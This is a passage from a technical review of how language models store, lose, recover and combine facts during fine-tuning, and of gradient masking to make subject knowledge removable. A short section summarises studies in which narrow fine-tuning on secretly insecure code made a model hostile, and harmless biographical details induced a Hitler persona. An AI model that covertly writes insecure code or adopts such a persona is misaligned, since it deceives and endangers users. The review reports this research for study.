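μ is the common direction, eᵢ is a random direction for fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the common part would come from wording such as "The hometown of … is", and the individual part from the name. Since the random directions are nearly perpendicular, any two keys overlap by about α.

One grid of weights, W₁, turns a key into a hidden state h. A normalisation step rescales h to a fixed length, and a second grid turns the result into a score for every possible answer.

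Suppose this memory now trains only on new facts. Let δ_b be the gradient of the loss on new fact b with respect to its hidden state, which serves as the error at that point. A gradient step changes W₁ by −η times the average of δ_b k_bᵀ. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore moves by

Δh_a = −η × average of (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −η α δ̄

where δ̄ is the mean error over the new facts. If we treat training as a continuous process, the old state moves at a rate of −α δ̄. Nothing in this expression depends on which old fact we choose, so all the old states move together in the same direction.

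This common shift is large only if the errors on the new facts are similar. At first, the memory's predictions for the new facts are spread over both halves of the answers. If all the right answers are in B's half, every error pushes the states towards that half, but if they come from both halves, most of the pushes cancel out.

A shift of this kind can hide a fact without damaging it. Suppose the right answer to a question about group A scores 5, the next best answer in A's half scores 3, and the best answer in B's half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in B's half, the best answer there rises to 6 and outscores the right one. The right answer still has the highest score in A's half, and it would have the highest score overall again if the shift went away.

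The full sequence of collapse, recovery and erosion appeared in the small memory only under three conditions:

- The keys had to share structure. With little in common between them, the memory forgot only gradually.
- The new answers had to lie in one region of the possible outputs. Drawing them from everywhere also led to gradual forgetting.
- The memory needed normalisation. Without it, the old facts collapsed and never came back.

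### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation fixes the total length of a state, so as the common shift grows, the part that identifies an individual fact shrinks. If that part has length 1 and the shift is perpendicular to it with length s, rescaling the whole state to length 1 reduces the individual part to 1/√(1 + s²), which is 0.71 when s is 1 and 0.45 when s is 2.

Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Shrinking these parts lowers the error, so training increases the shift that shrinks them. Once the memory has learned the new facts, the parts point to the right answers and shrinking them raises the error, so training reduces the shift. Old and new facts share the direction of this shift, so reducing it makes the old facts readable again too.

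In the equation that Palit and colleagues derive, the sign of one expression determines whether the shift grows or shrinks:

σ γ_common − s γ_individual

σ is the length of the individual part. γ_common measures how much the common direction favours the right new answers over the memory's current predictions, and γ_individual measures the same for the individual parts. At the start, γ_common is positive and γ_individual is negative, so the expression is positive and s grows. As soon as the memory predicts answers from B's half, γ_common drops to nearly zero, because the common direction cannot help it choose between answers within that half. When γ_individual becomes positive, s starts to fall towards σ γ_common / γ_individual. With σ = 1, γ_common = 0.1 and γ_individual = 1, for instance, it would settle at 0.1.

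Recovery is incomplete for several reasons. The updates that reverse the shift shrink as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the second grid of weights keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each old state also drifts in its own direction, because its key overlaps slightly more with some new keys than with others. Nothing reverses this drift, so it accumulates for as long as the new facts produce errors, and it causes the slow erosion at the end. When the memory got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

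### Testing the mechanism

The small memory could reproduce the pattern for a different reason, so the researchers intervened in the transformers themselves. They averaged the change in the output scores over all facts about the same attribute in group A, then subtracted this average from each fact's scores. In the transformer with MLPs, this raised recall at the lowest point from 53 to 99 percent. When they kept only the average change, recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower. Fact-specific changes therefore also contribute to the collapse, by causing failures among facts that the average change has already brought close to failing.

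The timing also fits, since the recovery seems to depend on how much the model has learned about the new people rather than on the number of steps. In the transformer without MLPs, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts at that point. The percentage is not a universal threshold, since it rose to 89 percent with only 125 new people.

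Two experiments on the small memory show that hiding and erosion need different remedies. In the first, blocking changes along the common direction at every step prevented the collapse completely, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45 percent of the old facts, compared with 51 percent without the block. In the second, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts throughout fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the remaining facts from 17 to 50 percent, but their final recall rose only from 54 to 62 percent. Replaying a few facts can keep others accessible but does little against erosion, which fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that replay mainly protects the facts it repeats.

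### Recovery in a pretrained model

These results all came from systems built to meet the three conditions. Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on ordinary text, and tracked 422 facts about the real world. In one set of runs, the new facts were about 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another, they were about real products whose manufacturers the model could not previously name. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

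At each point they also tested an edited copy of the model. For every weight matrix in the network layers, they computed the change since the start of fine-tuning and removed its strongest direction, a single rank-one piece:

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
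| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The model recalled 87 percent of the old facts before fine-tuning. With invented people, recall collapsed and then partly recovered, but at step 400 it was still less than half its original level. With real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

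The researchers think the difference depends on whether a name hints at the answer. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the model has to learn each fact individually. A product's name often hints at the kind of company that makes it, as a car model suggests a carmaker. For products, the common direction therefore remains useful for choosing among the new answers, and training does not push the model to undo the shift. This explanation is tentative, because the two sets of facts differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

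The edit shows that much of the lost knowledge was hidden, even when training never brought it back. By step 400, recall had fallen by 49 percentage points with invented people and 32 with real products. The edit restored 32 and 24 of those points, respectively, while removing a random rank-one piece of the same size made no difference. A rank-one piece can add only one fixed pattern to a matrix's output, so removing it could hardly supply hundreds of separate answers. The knowledge that the edit did not restore may have eroded, or it may be hidden in a way that this edit does not undo.

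The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it seems to have done more than return the model to an earlier point in fine-tuning. The edited model recalled 66 percent of the real products and 79 percent of the old facts. When the unedited model reached 66 percent on the products during fine-tuning, it recalled 72 percent of the old facts.

### Twenty facts in a row

A model in use may need many small updates, each applied to weights that the previous one changed. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

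One experiment compared two kinds of training data for teaching a model invented facts one after another. One kind repeated the same statement in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After learning the twentieth fact, the model answered new questions about the first nineteen. It got 1 percent right if it had learned every fact from repeated statements, and 46 percent if it had learned them from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3 and 37 percent.

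Varied examples might make a fact more durable, or they might make later training less harmful to earlier facts. To separate these possibilities, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one original fact in either way and then ten later facts in either way. These are the percentages of questions about the original fact that it still answered correctly:

| How the model learned the original fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
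|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training data for the later facts made a difference of about 38 points, while the data for the original fact had no clear effect.

Many of the facts that the model could no longer use had left a trace. In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the log-probability the model gave to a sentence stating the fact had kept 69 percent of the increase it gained when the model learned the fact. About 69 percent of the model's wrong answers in these 54 cases contained material from a fact it had learned later.

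This resembles the common shift, in which new answers crowd out old ones, and training on one sentence repeatedly is an extreme case of concentrated answers. But O'Neill and colleagues did not test for that mechanism, and their evidence that earlier knowledge survives is less direct than the evidence from Zheng and colleagues' retraining test. A model can still assign a sentence a fairly high probability without being able to use the fact it states, and some of the lasting increase might come from wording that several of the statements share.

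Two further problems make the comparison hard to interpret. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, and larger changes generally cause more forgetting. Even with varied examples, the twenty updates lowered the model's average score on 100 mathematics, MMLU and formatting questions from 81 to 62 percent, so damage to its general abilities, more than loss of the facts, may explain some of the missing answers.

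The source of the training text also mattered. In some runs, the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had the new fact in its prompt. It retained 27 to 31 percent of earlier facts when it trained on text it generated during training, compared with 13 percent when the copy had written the text in advance. *Retaining by Doing* found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own current output. Direct training on varied examples still did better than either method of imitation.

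Trying to keep the updates separate did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers added a penalty that pushed each LoRA update to read directions perpendicular to those read by earlier updates. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it. The overlap was already tiny, so the penalty had little to remove. Keeping updates perpendicular also does not stop an old question from activating a new update, because the question's key can have components that the old update never used.

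### Other ways of recovering lost knowledge

Forgotten material can return when a model trains on something else. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, going through them five times in the same order and taking ten gradient steps on each. During the second pass, the model's loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. More than half of the forgetting had disappeared before the model trained on the first article again.

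Yang and colleagues call this anticipatory recovery. It was stronger in larger models and did not occur when they shuffled the articles on each pass. The model never saw two articles together, so it could not have learned their order from the text. They found early evidence that articles close together in the sequence come to have similar representations. Training on an article's neighbours then improves predictions for the article itself, and this worked almost as well when they reversed the order of neighbouring articles. Palit and colleagues point out that training on unrelated associations had already restored forgotten ones in experiments with small networks in the 1980s and 1990s.

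Some lost abilities return without further training. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on earlier tasks either by giving the model part of a correct explanation or by adding a meaningless string to the instructions. The partial explanation might have revealed some of the answer, but the meaningless string could not have supplied any knowledge.

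Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repaired fine-tuned models by editing their weights. For each matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into rank-one pieces. They kept only the large pieces, on the theory that these carried the new task and the small ones were mostly noise. For a square matrix, they kept pieces at least about 2.9 times the median size.

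The tests covered two models, one with three billion weights and one with four billion. Each was fine-tuned separately on seven tasks and then scored on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning had lowered the score by at least three points in 30 of the 126 cases, and the repair recovered an average of 81 percent of the loss. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut the larger model's GSM8K score from 93.0 to 1.1 percent, and the repair recovered 88 percent of that loss. After the repair, the models kept 97 percent of their performance on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

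This repair deletes the small pieces of the weight change, whereas Palit and colleagues deleted the largest one. The two methods may address different kinds of damage. Only five of the 30 damaged cases were on tests of knowledge, and most of the others were on tests of mathematics, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions. The strongest direction accounts for less of the common shift as fine-tuning continues, so removing it works best early in fine-tuning.

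The theory about noise is also less well supported than the recovery. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights reversed 76 percent of the damage, although it kept fewer of the incidental gains from fine-tuning. Both methods move the model partway back to its original weights, which contain everything it knew before. The results show that someone who has those weights can reverse much of the damage, but they don't show that the fine-tuned model still holds the knowledge.

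Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, restored general scores to 93.4 percent of the original models' average by attaching a small extra network, without changing the fine-tuned weights. They produced this network with a method trained on labelled examples. Because the network may have supplied some of the missing ability, the result is weak evidence about what survived in the model.

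Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge, but that knowledge often returns after further training.

### What decides the balance

Later training can both hide earlier knowledge and erode it, often in the same run. Hiding comes from what the new examples have in common, and it can remove most of a model's recall within tens of steps. The loss is worst when the new answers are concentrated in one region and the new questions resemble old ones, and a larger learning rate increases it. Whether the hiding lasts depends on whether the direction the new examples share stays useful, as it did for the products and their manufacturers.

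Erosion depends on how much particular old and new facts overlap, as the interference rule predicts, and it increases with continued training. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, erosion was still minor at the end of fine-tuning, when retraining restored 96 percent accuracy. In the small memory, about half of the old facts were unavailable after 5,000 steps, even without a common shift hiding them. None of these experiments measured the ratio of hidden to eroded knowledge for a full post-training run such as Olmo 3's.

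Old knowledge can therefore lie beneath newer training in a loose sense, but that doesn't mean the model stores knowledge in layers by the order it was learned. Groups A and B are the clearest counterexample. The model learned both in the same period, yet the same later training hid A and left B readable because their answers differed. In the tests that taught Qwen3-4B an original fact in two ways, the fact's survival also depended mainly on the material that came later.

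Undoing the later training also removes some of the new knowledge. In OLMo 2 1B, removing the strongest direction of the weight change brought back many of the old facts but cut recall of the invented people from 90 to 40 percent, because the direction that hid the old knowledge also held part of the new.

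## Whether facts learned separately are combined

Knowledge that survives later training may still be of little use if the model cannot combine it with other knowledge. Sharing weights does not guarantee that it can. In the experiment with two copies of English, the model used the same weights for both copies, but a fact learned in one did not help it answer questions in the other.

Integration here means answering a question that requires facts which never appeared together in one training document, without writing out any reasoning. Written reasoning is excluded because it lets the model recall one fact at a time, and the facts must come from separate documents because the model might otherwise remember the combination.

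### Mixed and staged training

Answering a question about something a model has only read as a statement is a simple form of integration, because the model has to combine a fact from one text with an ability it learned from others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, then asked about the other half. When biographies and questions were mixed throughout training, the models answered 86.6 percent correctly. A companion paper in the same series (2023) reports that models that finished the biographies before seeing any questions answered only 9.7 percent correctly.

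Staged training reached over 96 percent accuracy when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, so the order of training was not the whole problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes suggest that with one fixed biography, a model could predict a person's employer from the name together with the earlier sentences, such as those on birthplace and university, but a question contains only the name. Varied biographies led the model to attach each fact to the name alone. They also improved answers about other people who had only one biography, so the models had apparently learned a more general way of storing facts.

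In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (May 2025), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues looked in the weights for the difference between staged and mixed training. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B, on statements about 10,000 invented people and questions about 5,000 of them. On questions about the other 5,000, Llama scored 35.9 percent after staged training and 74.7 percent after mixed training.

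For each weight, the researchers added up the changes that statements and questions had each caused:

influence on weight i = Σ (learning rate × gradient for weight i)

The sum runs over the training examples of one type. The researchers listed the 100 million weights that each type had influenced most, and called the weights on both lists shared parameters. These made up less than 2 percent of the model's weights. Mixed training produced 1.2 times as many of them as staged training, and the model depended on them far more after mixed training. Resetting them to their pretrained values cut accuracy from 74.7 to 8.7 percent after mixed training, but only from 35.9 to 29.2 percent after staged training. Resetting the same number of random weights had no comparable effect.

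The shared parameters were also concentrated. In the mixed-trained model, a tenth of the attention components contained over 60 percent of the shared attention parameters, and resetting that tenth removed more than 90 percent of the model's recall. Pythia showed similar patterns.

These weights may not hold the facts. Zhang and colleagues estimated influence from the gradients for only 20 people, and a weight that both statements and questions change strongly may belong to a lookup mechanism used for every person. The concentration in attention supports this explanation, as does the shared retrieval mechanism that Zucchet and colleagues found. Mixed training may mainly teach the model to retrieve a fact in the same way for both statements and questions.

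### Facts in reverse

A language model may recall even a well-learned fact in only one direction. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but could name the celebrity child when given the parent in only 33 percent. Models they fine-tuned on invented facts stated in one direction also failed when asked in the other.

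The linear memory from earlier has the same limitation. A query with a fact's key k returns its value v, but a query with v returns v (k · v), which is zero if k and v are perpendicular. The grid still stores the link, since multiplying v by the transposed grid would return k, but the memory only multiplies queries by the original grid.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test of the reversal curse needs a valid inverse relation. For example, "Rex is a dog" does not imply "A dog is Rex", so a model that learns the first sentence and fails on the second is not showing the reversal curse.

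Models can be trained to overcome the reversal curse, but they apparently do so by storing the fact twice, once in each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that models answered reversed questions only if they had been explicitly trained to predict the entity the question asks for. The models' activations were consistent with a separate entry for each direction, and there was little evidence of a single entry that worked both ways.

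### Two-step questions

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran the most direct test of whether models combine facts learned separately. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two facts in a pair never shared a document, and each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. The test used the other 243 pairs.

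The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and combined them well when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the right answer was no more probable than a random answer from the test set.

The same research found conditions in which models succeed:

- Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts that shared a training document, though this may reflect a direct link between Russ and Showing.
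- It could also combine them when both were in the prompt.
- It answered about 20 percent of two-step questions correctly when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. For instance, it learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then had to name Scala's creator. It knew about 65 percent of the pretrained facts that these questions needed.

Only the last of these is integration in the strict sense.

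Language models can fail to combine separate facts even when they learn them in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 percent of single-fact questions but almost no questions that required combining facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" For some of the invented people, the researchers then added texts that combined facts without naming the friend. Accuracy on new questions about these people rose to 54 percent, and to 76 percent with a wider mix of formats. For people left out of such texts, it never exceeded 2 percent. The researchers suggest that the models learned associations about particular people from these texts instead of a general way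 to combine facts.

Models have difficulty combining facts even when all the facts are in the prompt, so storage doesn't explain all of the difficulty. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) gave models a prompt containing three birth years, along with three sentences that each matched one person's birth year to another's (Bob's to Ann's, for example). The models then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33 percent of the time. Transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time, and most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

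### One question through the network layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced how several models process questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer is Yoko Ono, and John Lennon is the bridge, the unnamed entity that connects the two facts. To read an internal state, the researchers inserted it into another prompt that led the model to describe the entity the state represented.

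Llama 3 8B has 32 network layers, and on questions it answered correctly, the process went roughly like this:

1. At the word "Imagine", early network layers add information about the song. The bridge first became readable there at layer 9 on average.
2. Attention carries information about Lennon to "is", the last word of the prompt.
3. Later network layers use it to retrieve his spouse. The answer first became readable at "is" at around layer 13 or 14.

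Each network layer runs only once, in order. Suppose the MLPs that can retrieve Lennon's spouse are in layers 10 to 14. They can use the information about Lennon if it reaches "is" by layer 9, but if it arrives at layer 16, they have already run without it. The same MLPs still work for "The spouse of John Lennon is", because the prompt already contains Lennon's name.

The first fact therefore must be stored early enough in the network, and the second must be stored at least partly in layers that run after the bridge is available. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at layer 9 on average when the model combined the two facts, but at layer 12 when it had learned both facts and failed to combine them.

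Biran and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a state from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue, so that it could use the early layers again. This produced the right answer in up to 66 percent of the cases where the model had failed. That figure is an upper estimate, because they counted a success if any combination of layers worked.

Longer questions do not always follow this sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that all the two-step questions it tested did, but on four-step questions the final answer often became readable before the bridges. A model may recall likely answers from the question's wording before it has worked out the steps.

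### Why the right order is not enough

Balesni and colleagues found that models never succeeded in combining two invented facts learned separately. Timing alone does not explain this, because two facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, so models should succeed about that often. Even when they trained the first fact of each pair into roughly the first 12 layers and the second into the next 12, the model did no better than chance.

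Two linear memories in sequence suggest what else can go wrong. Let grid A store that Lennon performed "Imagine", and let a later grid B store that Ono is Lennon's spouse:

A = v_Lennon k_Imagineᵀ and B = v_Ono k_Lennonᵀ

With keys of length 1, sending the output of A into B gives

B A k_Imagine = v_Ono (k_Lennon · v_Lennon)

The result depends on how well the pattern that A writes for Lennon matches the pattern that B reads as Lennon. If the two patterns are perpendicular, the result is zero, even though each grid works perfectly by itself. Learning the first fact only requires a pattern that makes the model output "Lennon", not one that also works as a key for other facts.

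*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) provides good evidence for this explanation in real models. Shi reports fine-tuning three models with seven or eight billion weights on changed facts, such as a new citizenship for a person, and then asking two-step questions, such as who leads that person's country. The models stated the new facts almost perfectly but answered only 30 percent of the two-step questions correctly. With their original facts, they had answered 51 to 54 percent of the corresponding questions correctly.

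Shi then replaced the model's state at the phrase describing the new country with the state the original model had after processing the country's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy to about 55 percent, from between 21 and 28 percent depending on how the model had learned the fact. The model could therefore carry out the second step once the country was represented in a form it could use.

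Training can also produce this form directly. Shi added a term to the loss:

extra loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the model's state at a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person, and e is the original model's state after reading the new country's name. Another term kept other people's states unchanged. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71 percent, higher than with the models' original knowledge. With training on extra practice questions that required reasoning, accuracy was between 27 and 34 percent. The method works only if the model already represents the bridge well, so it would not directly help with an invented person like Hay.

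An experiment with small networks links the layers where a fact is stored to the form in which it was learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts and some two-step combinations of them. It could combine facts in new ways only if the second fact had served as a second step in training. For the other facts, the lower layers had learned to retrieve the answer and the upper layers only to turn it into a token, so the upper layers could not look up the fact from a bridge (the answer to the first step).

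Running the same four layers twice largely solved this, because the second pass could use everything the first had stored. It is less clear whether such looped networks would work in ordinary training. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that their looped model learned to combine facts when it was trained to predict only the answers. When it was trained to predict every token, as language models are, this ability appeared and then declined.

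### How recent models do

Large models have improved considerably. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them in January 2026 on questions that combine unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The answer is radon, because Tesla died at 86. These are the percentages of correct answers without written reasoning:

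| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models Greenblatt tested were at or near chance on four-step questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which added no information but gave the models more tokens to process. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46 percent on two-step questions and Opus 17 percent. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt rejected any answer that came with reasoning, but may have missed some hidden reasoning.

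Models combine facts much more often with some kinds of bridge than with others. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80 percent of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. Most of Greenblatt's questions have numbers as bridges, so Gemini's score suggests progress on a difficult type of question.

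*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that found that making models larger would not by itself close the gap between knowing facts and combining them. Greenblatt's results do not refute this, since newer models also differ from GPT-4 in their training. A gap remained in March 2026, when *Omanic* reported that the models it tested averaged only about 60 percent on direct answers to multi-step questions, even when they had answered every individual step correctly.

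### Hints scattered over many documents

Training can also combine information before anyone asks a question. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements of the distances between known cities and a city labelled only with a code number. No document said which city this was, but the models could, without written reasoning, say that it was Paris and answer further questions about it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated hidden facts.

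Training favours this inference more than it favours finding the birthplace of Russ's spouse, even though this inference seems harder. Every distance statement contains the same code number, and representing that number similarly to Paris lowers the loss on all of them. Under the interference rule, learning one statement would then help with the others, and the small changes would add up. Training doesn't similarly favour connecting Russ with Showing, because the loss on both statements is already low once the model can complete each one separately.

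### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

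The comparison suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code. A change that makes harmful behaviour more likely in general also makes flawed code more likely, and a gradient step is not inherently biased towards changes that affect only code.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues (December 2025), describes cases closer to combining facts. Fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. No single detail identified him, but the model connected them with what it had learned about him in pretraining and took on his persona.

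These results support the shared-weights view for general traits more than for individual facts. A trait such as hostility, or a sense of the period, can affect answers on any subject, so training on one subject can change it across all subjects. A person's birthplace affects few answers, and the model may use it only when a question leads directly to it.

### What training joins by itself

Ordinary training combines separate pieces of information when a single change to the model improves its predictions on all of them. This is true of the clues about Paris and the examples of insecure code. Training can also make some facts from pretraining usable together, but unevenly, as the difference between facts linked by a country and facts linked by a year shows.

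Whether models make other connections depends on how the training data presents the facts. Varied biographies or mixed training can let a model use a stated fact to answer questions, and reversed examples can let it recall the fact in the other direction. For two-step questions, models may need examples that use the particular fact as the second step, or training like Shi's that puts the bridge in a readable form. Covering longer chains this way quickly becomes impractical. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that small models needed exponentially more training data and linearly more layers as the number of steps grew.

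When a model has newly learned two facts without such preparation, the most reliable way to get it to combine them is to have it reason in writing. Once the model has written "Hay", the name enters the first network layer as an ordinary token. This is the form in which the model learned facts about Hay, and every network layer can now use it.

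## Whether separate storage can be trained in, and what it costs

Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, not for keeping a subject such as biology in one removable part. Separable subjects might therefore be rare because of how developers train models rather than because of what networks can do. Several research groups have tested this by changing the training procedure.

### Choosing which weights a text can change

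One way to keep what a model learns about a subject in one part of the network is to stop texts on that subject from changing weights anywhere else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this. The model makes its predictions as usual, but a mask blocks some of the paths back through the network when the gradient is calculated. The researcher sets the mask according to the text, and so controls which parts of the network each text can change.

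In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights on web text. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one of the numbers in the token's state, across most of the network's depth. After training, that number was most closely tied to "California", but also to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", for which they had not restricted the gradient. They call this effect absorption, meaning that a part trained on a narrow set of examples also takes in related material.

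They then used the method to remove knowledge. They added neurons to a small model, routed selected tokens from children's stories about trees and forests to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the tree stories, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each network layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for biology. Training then treated each article in one of three ways:

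1. For articles labelled as biology, the whole model made predictions, and the computer calculated the gradient for every weight. It then set the gradient to zero outside the reserved part, so only the reserved weights changed.
2. For a tenth of the other articles, the computer set the reserved weights to zero before the model made its predictions. The remaining weights had to learn to work without them.
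3. The rest of the articles counted as unlabelled. They went through an ordinary gradient step, which could change any weight.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The main change from the earlier version is to mask weight gradients instead of activation gradients. Masking an activation's gradient also changes the training signal for everything before it in the network. On the Wikipedia task, the earlier version finished training at about the level that a model trained without biology articles had reached a fifth of the way through its training.

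Shilov and colleagues compared their model with two others, one trained without biology articles and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles. They expressed each result as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have saved and still reached the same loss:

| Test articles | Gradient masking, after deletion | Trained without biology | Trained without biology and related subjects |
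|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The first figure means that an ordinary model would match the edited model's biology loss after 1 percent of its training. The slowdown on general subjects is small, given as 6 percent in the paper's main text and 5 percent elsewhere. The two filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because they used the same compute to train on more general articles.

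The researchers also tested whether the biology knowledge was gone or just hidden, by fine-tuning each model on a mixture that was half biology. The model with its reserved weights deleted took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's biology loss, the same as the model trained without biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on the target subject, needed only 50. By this test, deleting the reserved weights removed most of the knowledge, whereas RMU mainly hid it.

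Removing biology this way had two further drawbacks. The edited model lost much more performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model trained without biology articles did. Absorption may explain this, since it would draw biology from medical articles into the reserved part, probably along with some medicine. The complete model was also poor at biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85 percent less compute, presumably because biology articles could train so few weights.

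A looser version reserved 256 neurons per network layer and let biology articles change some shared weights. This reduced the biology penalty before deletion from 85 to 30 percent, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99 to 88 percent. A developer who wants both a model that knows biology and a copy that doesn't therefore has to compromise.

All these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small for meaningful scores on tests of specialist knowledge.

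### Why unlabelled text drifts to the reserved weights

What the model learns from unlabelled biology text mostly doesn't spread through it as usual, even though this text can change any weight. The earlier formula for an MLP's output, Σ mᵢ vᵢ, suggests why. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to this output, the gradient for neuron i's pattern vᵢ is its activation mᵢ multiplied by δ. The patterns of strongly active neurons therefore change most.

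Suppose training on labelled articles has made a reserved neuron respond to biology. On an unlabelled passage about enzymes, its activation is 4, while a general neuron's is 0.5. One gradient step therefore changes the pattern the reserved neuron adds to the output eight times as much as it changes the general neuron's. Each pattern is multiplied by its neuron's activation again when it is added to the output, so the reserved neuron contributes 64 times as much to the improvement as the general neuron. This reduces the remaining error, which leaves less for other neurons to learn.

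Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. Without masks, Spanish stories produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English stories did, relative to the size of the weights. In the general weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up there. The researchers suggest that gradient direction also matters.

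To measure how much did end up there, they defined

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same Spanish loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run

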